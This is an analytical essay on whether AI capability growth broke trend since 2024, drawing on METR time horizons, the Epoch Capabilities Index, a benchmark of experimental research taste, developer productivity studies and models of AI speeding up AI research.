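AI capabilities can grow unevenly even when chips and training compute grow steadily. Several research groups measure capabilities directly, and most of their series seem to bend upward at some point since the start of 2024. A bend may be a trend break, part of a smooth curve, or a result of how the researchers built the test.

### How to test for a break

Suppose a quantity doubles once a year for four years and then twice a year for another four. Counted in doublings since the start, the yearly readings are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. The best-fitting straight line rises by 1.5 doublings a year and explains 97% of the variation (an R² of 0.97), even though the growth rate doubled halfway through. The line's errors are a better sign of the change, because the readings lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle.

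Two separate lines fit these readings perfectly. But two lines can never fit worse than one, even if nothing has changed, because both can simply copy the single line. The question is whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. The usual measure is the Chow F statistic. If S₁ is the squared error around one line, S₂ the squared error around two, and n the number of readings, then

F = [(S₁ − S₂)/2] / [S₂/(n − 4)].

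The numerator is the improvement in fit for each of the two parameters that the second line adds, and the denominator is the remaining noise. With 17 readings, S₁ = 18 and S₂ = 4, F is about 23. If a researcher had chosen the break date in advance, chance alone would produce an F above 3.8 only 5% of the time.

Researchers usually don't know the date of a break, so they test every possible date and keep the largest F. With 17 readings and at least three on each side, that gives 12 dates. If the 12 tests were independent, a series with no break would still have a 46% chance of at least one F above 3.8. The real chance is lower because the tests share most of their data, but it is well above 5%.

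The *sup-F test*, which the econometrician Donald Andrews developed, corrects for this search. It compares the largest F in the real data with the largest F that the same search finds in series without a break. Researchers can generate those series with a *bootstrap*:

1. Fit a single line and record how far each reading lies from it.
2. Add randomly chosen misses back to the line, which gives an artificial series with similar noise and no break.
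3. Search the artificial series for its largest F.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as large as the real one.

A small p-value means that a single straight line describes the data badly, but it doesn't establish that growth changed on a particular date. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that, with enough data, the test also rejects the single line when the true trend is a smooth curve. Fitting a separate line to each half of a noiseless parabola removes 15/16 of the single line's squared error, although the parabola has no break. The difference matters for forecasting because growth continues at its new rate after a break but keeps getting faster along an upward curve.

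### METR's time horizons

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks and got three quite different doubling times, depending on the starting year. The table projects each doubling time forward from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

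| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for 8 May 2026 | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 9.5 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 13 hours | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 19 hours | 93 hours |

Choosing a starting year therefore also means deciding whether the trend broke. The starting point is uncertain too, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At the middle rate, that interval gives forecasts of 20 to 84 hours for November 2026, a range almost as wide as the one in the table.

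In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less (METR, 2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the fastest rate. The correction lowers all the forecasts but hardly changes the growth rates. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and that of the first version of GPT-4 stayed the same, the doubling time between them would lengthen from about 151 days to 159.

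Later models exceeded most of these forecasts. Anthropic cites a METR figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, more than any of the three rates implies for that month. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon The Decoder reported as at least 16 hours. That is well above the two slower forecasts and compatible with the fastest. If the starting point is 20% lower, the fastest forecast for that day falls to 15.5 hours, below the reported horizon.

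This is some evidence that the faster growth since 2024 continued into 2026, but it comes from the least reliable part of the scale. METR added Mythos Preview and its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same day. In its February progress report, METR (2026) had already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of the tasks. The longest tasks take people up to about 30 hours, so the set can't distinguish a horizon of 37 hours from one of 93. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart ends with Mythos Preview.

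### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI tracks progress over the same period without using human completion times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a break in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.352 to 0.689 on the paper's own scale, a factor of 1.95. This was just short of the doubling in slope that the paper had used as its threshold for detecting an acceleration in tests on simulated data. Epoch AI later analyzed data to December 2025 and found that the best ECI score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year.

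The paper points out that METR's doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four, which would be a similar acceleration of about 1.75 times. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but they rate many of the same models, so a few unusually weak models in 2023 or strong ones in 2025 would create a bend in both series.

Many people attribute the acceleration to *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The evidence is mostly timing. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Estimated break dates are imprecise, so the gap doesn't rule out this explanation, but the first models above the old trend may have improved for another reason.

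Evidence also suggests that written reasoning makes a large difference to what models can do. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* studies tasks that models must answer without a written chain of thought ("no-CoT"). Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected time horizons on such tasks to pass 7 minutes only by 2028. METR's horizons for models that could reason in writing were already several hours at the time. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of written reasoning.

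The acceleration might not last if reinforcement learning for reasoning caused it. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. As with post-training in general, spending on it can grow faster than total compute spending only while it is a small share of the total.

Growth in the best ECI score had not slowed by September 2026. Epoch AI estimated it at 14 points a year since September 2024, using data up to 1 September. GPT-6 Astra then scored 167, 17 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 13 months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, so the index shows one acceleration around 2024 and no clear change since. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic sped up again after October 2025 may still be right, because one company's models can improve faster without the best score across all companies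 rising faster.

### A predicted plateau

In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data are as compatible with a coming plateau as with exponential growth. They first fitted a single S-curve to 15 models that METR had counted as state of the art. An S-curve grows fastest at its inflection point, where it has reached half its ceiling. They dated that point to 6 June 2025, so by their estimate growth was already slowing.

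The best models in the middle of 2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes on METR's old tasks, so this implied a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in the data and scored 289 minutes on those tasks. The interval around that score included horizons below 200 minutes, but Mythos Preview's horizon was about five times the implied ceiling.

Their main proposal has two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

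horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Both curves depend on the model's release date, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Because the parts multiply, growth can continue after one of them levels off. Suppose an ability is the product of three parts that each grow by 10% a month. It grows by 33% a month at first, 21% after one part levels off, and 10% after the second does, then stops growing when the third does. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly staggered S-curves rises exponentially at first, slows as its parts level off, and ends in a plateau.

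In the fit to METR's data, the base curve passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

The S-curves also fit the past data better, but this is weak evidence. The mean squared error, in squared minutes, was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so that an error by a factor of two counts equally for every AI model. In squared minutes, predicting double the actual horizon adds 25 for an AI model with a 5-minute horizon and 22,500 for one with a 150-minute horizon, so the result depends mainly on the newest AI models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that their two-part model has more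 parameters, and that they tested it only on the data they used to fit it.

Newer models provide a better test. A seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the data, gives a horizon of about six hours in early July 2026, and the two-part model gives a similar figure. Mythos Preview had already passed 16 hours by May, so both forecasts were too low even before they diverged.

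METR has no reliable time horizons from after July, so its data can't be used to check directly for the plateau. The ECI shows no sign of one, since Astra's September score was on or slightly above the existing trend. Astra also did far better than expected on tasks done without written reasoning, and performance on these is close to what the base curve describes. Its horizon on those tasks was probably 15 to 40 minutes, while the forecast from data up to April was that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because it comes from one model on a nearly saturated set of tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with a base curve that has been levelling off since 2024.

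The plateau has therefore not appeared on schedule, but the evidence covers only a few months after it was due. The more general argument, that exponential growth needs a new breakthrough whenever the gains from an old one run out, is still plausible but difficult to test, because anyone can explain continued growth afterwards by adding a third S-curve. Ge and colleagues leave open whether another advance as large as reasoning will arrive, and adding more points to METR's chart won't make it possible to tell in advance.

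### A break in how well AI designs experiments

The clearest statistical break is in a newer series from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn call this skill experimental research taste. They gave 20 models eight unpublished AI research problems, such as selecting good training data. The models only proposed experiments and read reports on them. The same coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code, so a model couldn't raise its score by being better at programming.

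Each model made six attempts at every problem, and each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same limits, with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

The *compute multiplier* is the amount of computing the expert needs to reach a score, divided by the amount the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert used all 40 hours and the model matched the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model's final score was lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's final score. For example, if the model needed 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after 4, the multiplier is 0.1. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

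Jaffe and Sherburn fitted trends to the 17 models that were at the frontier when released. They searched for a break as described above, using 3,000 artificial series. They then repeated the search on a second score from the same attempts, the *performance multiplier*, which compares final results regardless of the computing used to reach them.

| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
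| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months before December 2025, 3.0 months since | 14.6 months throughout |
| 95% interval | 6.6 to 54 months before, 1.7 to 5.0 since | 8.4 to 29.8 months |

Two trend lines leave 4% of the variation in the compute multiplier unexplained, compared with 18% for one line. The best-fitting break date is 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the problems and attempts, only 48% of the samples put the break on that date, and most of the others put it at a nearby release. The evidence that a break occurred is stronger than the evidence for its exact date. Jaffe and Sherburn varied the analysis in many ways, including how they linked weak and strong models to the human baseline, and at least 91% of samples still showed a break in all but one variation. The exception left out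 the two newest models, and 82% of its samples showed a break.

This is good evidence that the compute multiplier didn't grow along a single exponential, but much weaker evidence about the new growth rate. A doubling time of 3.0 months means 16-fold growth over a year, but the ends of the interval give about 5-fold and 130-fold. Only six of the 17 models came out before GPT-5.2, so the old rate is uncertain too. As with any sup-F test, a smooth upward curve could also have produced the result.

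The size of a measured improvement depends heavily on the choice of score. Between Claude Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose only from 1.11 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose from 1.29 to 2.30. The two can differ this much because results improve slowly late in a long project. If the last 20 hours of work add only a few percent to the score, a model that finishes a few percent higher than an expert may have reached the expert's result in half the time.

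The right score depends on the question. The compute multiplier measures how far AI stretches a limited supply of chips, while the performance multiplier measures how good AI's research results are. The second test doesn't prove that performance grew steadily, because a moderate break would be easy to miss in 17 noisy readings.

The sup-F test corrects for searching many dates for a break, but not for searching many measures. If researchers test 20 steady series at the 5% level, they should expect to find one false break, and readers are more likely to hear about the series with the false break than about the other 19. TasteVal's p-value is small enough to stay significant after a correction for multiple measures. Many of the bends that people point out on benchmark charts are reported without a p-value.

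### Changes in the tasks and the scoring

When METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had re-estimated only some of the models, but the doubling time also fell for the same models. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, it is about 172 days with the old results and 151 with the new, because the estimate for GPT-4 fell by 35% while the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. This shift is much smaller than the difference between the seven-month trend and growth since 2024, so it can't account for the whole acceleration. But a chart that combined old results for old models with new results for new ones would have shown a bend caused partly by the change in tasks.

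METR changed its testing software at the same time. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes under the new software, while the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Such changes make the last few points on a chart a poor basis for concluding that the trend has broken, though they don't push it consistently in one direction.

The best protection against a false break is to run old models on the new test. METR reran 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, but none from before 2023. Some old models were no longer available, and others couldn't use the new software without large changes. The 196.5-day trend therefore still combines results from both task sets. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a longer series has to join several tests, and each join can create a false break.

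Errors in the human times could have a similar effect. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for using contrived tasks and a very small, biased sample of people. If those people took twice as long as typical experts on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be correct. An error that grew with task length would also distort the doubling time. If the times were right for 10-minute tasks but twice too long for 10-hour tasks, the series would show about six doublings between those lengths when there had really been about five.

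Such an error would be hard to detect, because METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Its results for the frontier models of 2026 depend on these long tasks far more than its results for earlier models did. A change in the trend around eight hours could therefore come from the switch to estimated times.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis suggests that the acceleration in METR's time horizons since 2024 is not a side effect of the 2-to-30-minute tasks. Tasks across that range are about equally hard for AI, and the best models passed through much of it in 2024, just when growth seemed to speed up, so their horizons could have risen quickly without a matching gain in ability. But METR's method uses results from tasks of every length, and its published horizons follow a general ability score almost exactly (R² = 0.996).

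Nobody knows how difficulty rises with length for longer tasks. If two-day and two-week tasks are about equally hard for AI, a small gain in ability could let a model complete both, and the measured horizon would jump. If difficulty rises steeply after one day, the horizon could stall while ability keeps growing. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's difficulty against its human time, which would show where difficulty levels off or rises steeply.

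A trend on one kind of task may also not hold for others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, often with less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. On video-understanding tasks, the time a task took humans was a poor guide to whether AI could do it, so a change in the slope of that trend would be hard to interpret.

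Even a real break in ability doesn't show what caused it. Around the end of 2025, developers were increasing reinforcement learning, letting models reason for longer and using AI in their own research. A plot of ability against release date can't separate the effects of these changes. Reasoning effort alone can make a large difference. In TasteVal, raising it from the lowest setting to the highest increased Opus 5.0's compute multiplier from 0.58 to 1.29, equivalent to about three and a half months of progress at the new rate.

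Plotting one measure against another can narrow down the possible causes of a break. Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the compute multiplier against the ECI. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7-point rise in the ECI before GPT-5.2 and has doubled with every 4.6-point rise since (p = 0.003 for the break). The ECI kept rising at about its usual pace, so faster progress in general ability can't explain the change. Something made models better at designing experiments in particular, or at the kind of experiments that TasteVal rewards. To identify it, researchers would have to vary the possible causes one at a time, for example by training otherwise similar models with different amounts of reinforcement learning and giving them the same problems.

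## AI systems as a new input to AI research

One possible cause of the recent breaks is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Yudkowsky's prediction of runaway acceleration assumed that AI would do all of the research. People still direct the research, so studies can only measure how much AI helps the people who use it. Most of the evidence is about programming, which is only part of AI research.

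### Randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers described each task before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it, so longer code or work split into smaller pieces couldn't improve the result for AI. When AI was allowed, most of them used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

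The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings showed that developers working with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and the developers already knew them well. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or better models.

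METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but the estimate for the returning developers is a speedup, whereas the first trial found a slowdown.

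METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI cuts three of them to two hours but doesn't help with the rest, AI saves 24% of the total time. If the developer holds back those three tasks, the trial will find no saving.

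METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record their time. METR considers the trial very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, which makes this new driver harder to detect by experiment.

### Field studies

Studies of ordinary work avoid this problem but can't assign AI at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main code. The average active developer went from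 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Some of that increase may have had other causes. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more.

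Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. We trust the direction of the effect more than any of the estimates of its size.

Developers don't seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but only by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. That may partly explain why METR's first trial, which used large and mature projects, found no benefit.

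*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code reaches users. It studies more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matches each with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

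| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits therefore came with only a 30% increase in releases. The same paper looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps rose overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people need more time to find them.

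### How the bottleneck moves

Suppose a team can write 10 changes a week, review 12 and test 15, and its customers can use 18. Writing is the bottleneck, so the team delivers 10. If AI lets it write 30, it delivers 12, only 20% more, because reviewers can't check more than that. If the team then automates review, testing limits it to 15. If it automates testing too, it delivers 18, the most its customers can use.

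Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. With equal weights in the CES function, unlimited code would therefore raise output at the next stage by at most 26%, unless people at that stage worked more or AI took over some of their work.

The company that He and colleagues studied reached the limit of what its human reviewers could handle and used automated review to go beyond it. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment.

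The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But this coarse measure would miss code that works and will be hard to maintain later.

There are signs of the same shift in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. By the end of the period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, a share that had hardly changed since early 2024. For the contributors with the most signs of automation, the share reviewed by a human fell below 30%. AI can't explain the whole gap, because humans reviewed only about half of those contributors' pull requests even before they had AI agents.

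In AI research, faster programming could also move the bottleneck to the chips that experiments need or to human judgement.

### What people in AI companies report

Surveys are cheap to run and can cover research as well as programming, but METR's first trial showed how wrong people can be about their own speed. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers. It asked about the value of their work as well as their speed, because AI can make people faster at things that hardly matter. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it without AI.

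The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR checked the claims of seven people who reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could see the work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

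Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a similar March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

Anthropic could also attribute more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026 to Claude, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably conservative, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code from other automatic tools.

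The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude's share would be about 6.4 times an engineer's entire 2024 output, so most of it can't be replacing code that people used to write. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at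 AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, explains how Anthropic produced the ratings. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so Anthropic's product was rating its own contribution. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its key metrics.

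Even if every rating is right, the jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change. Suppose we score AI's independence on each task from 0 to 100, and AL4 starts at 80. If a quarter of the tasks score between 75 and 80, a 5-point improvement moves all of them to AL4, and the index jumps even though AI has become only slightly more independent.

The same month, OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration*, announcing that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

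### Share of the work, pace of research and capability trend

We can't infer much about the pace of research from a rise in the share of work done by AI. If Claude leads 26% of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, then research becomes at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast, even if Claude finishes its part instantly. If Claude takes as long as people did, the pace doesn't change. The gain could exceed 35% only if AI also speeds up the work that people still lead, as it may well do at AL3.

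Faster research may also be hard to see in the capability trend, because part of that trend comes from larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling either training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the ECI. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, they add about ten and seven points respectively, for a total close to the measured 14 to 16. Making algorithmic progress 50% faster would then add only 3.5 points a year, a change that could easily go unnoticed in one year's data.

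The rise in the share of code written by AI is well established. The companies reported their own figures, but He and colleagues found that AI wrote about 90% of pull requests at a company that doesn't develop frontier models, so Anthropic's 80% is easy to believe. It is also fairly clear that AI now speeds up much programming.

The evidence for a faster overall pace of research is thinner. It consists mainly of staff estimates and METR's assessment at Anthropic, which attributed most of a 1.9-fold acceleration in the company's capability scores to AI. By the arithmetic above, if compute growth did not change, algorithmic progress would have to be about three times as fast as before to make the scores rise 1.9 times as fast. That is a large effect to infer from a year of scores and partly redacted evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had found no sustained doubling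 of its pace attributable to AI. The two findings are compatible because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below 2.

If METR is right, the capability trend has steepened at one company. Nobody has shown this for the industry as a whole, where the best ECI score has risen at about the same rate since 2024. TasteVal's break in experimental design suggests that AI is getting better at an important part of research, but it doesn't measure how fast laboratories are moving.

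### Is the feedback strong enough?

AI can speed up AI research without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that ideas get harder to find, and that developers need exponentially more resources just to maintain the current pace. Better AI may be one of those resources. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and he says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

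In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback loop sustains itself if its strength, a product of three factors, exceeds 1. Their rough figures imply a strength of a little over 0.5. Naam puts it between 0.1 and 0.2, if he means strength in the same sense. The difference could come from how much research depends on experiments. If experiments are half of the research input and hard to replace, the strength falls to about 0.2.

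A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still greatly speed up progress. If people, money and chips alone would produce steady progress at rate g, a loop of strength P raises the long-run rate to g/(1 − P), because each improvement helps produce a further, smaller one.

| Strength of the loop (P) | Long-run pace, relative to no loop | How many times stronger it would have to be to sustain itself |
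|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

Naam's estimate therefore implies that feedback makes algorithmic progress 10% to 25% faster in the long run. The lasting threefold speed-up that METR's result seems to require would imply a feedback strength of about 0.7. But the speed-up could be temporary, caused by a single large improvement in AI tools. Naam's estimate will be much too low if Anthropic's scores keep rising at the new rate for several years without faster growth in compute, but it may be about right if the rise in scores slows.

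Anthropic made the case for a stronger loop in June, before Naam's essay appeared. It argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and AI is good at this. In one test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these figures don't translate into faster training of real models.

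Anthropic concludes that progress would compound even if AI never learned to choose good research problems. If choosing a direction takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI does the rest, one researcher can direct up to 20 times as many projects. We think this is a good reply to the claim that AI must match human judgement before it can speed up research.

It is a weaker reply to Naam, whose argument is about the strength of the whole loop. Twenty times as many projects may need up to twenty times as many chips for experiments. Anthropic acknowledges that the work still requires compute, and that human code review has already become a bottleneck there.

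Judgement may also matter more than its 5% share, because it determines whether the other 95% is worth doing. Anthropic tested models' judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, asking them to suggest the next step from the same starting point. A Claude model acting as judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

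Growth could also be faster than exponential without becoming an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It requires the *generation time*, the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes, to shrink rapidly towards zero. Suppose each generation of AI takes six months to build, and the first four improve on their predecessors by factors of 2, 3, 4 and 5. After two years, AI is 120 times as capable by this measure. If the pattern continues, growth keeps accelerating, but capability never becomes infinite at a finite date. Developers can shorten a generation by automating the programming and much of the analysis. Training runs are harder to shorten, and at the frontier they have recently been getting longer.

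## How AI forecasts allow for breaks and how they have fared

Forecasters of AI progress have to decide how to account for a shortage of chips, a deliberate pause, or AI that speeds up its own development. They mainly use four methods, each of which handles new factors differently: extending a capability curve, forecasting the drivers of capability and deriving capability from them, simulating how AI feeds back into AI research, and pooling many people's judgement.

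### Extending the curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* makes a simple extrapolation from OpenAI's o1, which was released in December 2024 and had a time horizon of 39 minutes. Time horizons had been doubling every 218 days. A month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is roughly eight doublings away, so if this trend continued, AI should reach it about 4.8 years after o1, in late 2029. The date would be only seven months earlier if o1's true horizon were twice as long, but more than two years earlier if the doubling time were four months.

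METR expected limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat, and automated AI research to speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours, but the calculation includes neither. A new factor affects this kind of forecast only after it has changed the data. By May 2026, the trend line extended from o1 gave a horizon of about 3.4 hours, while METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, on a somewhat different set of tasks.

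A forecaster can instead assign a probability to a break in advance. Suppose a capability doubles every four months, and at the start of each year there is a 20% chance that the doubling time permanently lengthens to eight months. Extending the original trend gives nine doublings in three years, or 512-fold growth.

| When the break comes | Probability | Growth after three years | Time to reach 512-fold |
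|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 20% | 23-fold | 6 years |
| Start of year 2 | 16% | 64-fold | 5 years |
| Start of year 3 | 12.8% | 181-fold | 4 years |
| No break | 51.2% | 512-fold | 3 years |

The median is still 512-fold, the same as the single line, so someone who reads only the median won't notice the risk. But there is a 49% chance of falling short by a factor of nearly three or more, and a 20% chance of falling short by a factor of 23. Over six years, the median is also lower than the single line, at about 11,600-fold compared with 262,000-fold.

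Breaks can also speed growth up. If the 20% is split evenly between a doubling time of eight months and one of two months, the three-year median is again 512-fold, but the average is above 26,000-fold because a break to faster growth in the first year produces 18 doublings. An average is therefore a poor summary of such a forecast, and a range is much more useful.

The 20% is made up for the example, and no data on AI can supply the real figure. Each of the other three methods in effect replaces the 20% with something better.

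### Forecasting the drivers

Genewein and colleagues multiply three growth rates: computing power per dollar (1.5-fold a year), investment in hardware (2.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (3-fold). The product is about 11-fold, which they round down to 10-fold a year. A forecaster who expects one of these rates to change can adjust that rate alone.

Predicting capability from computing power is harder. Genewein and colleagues say that exponential growth in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) might produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between.

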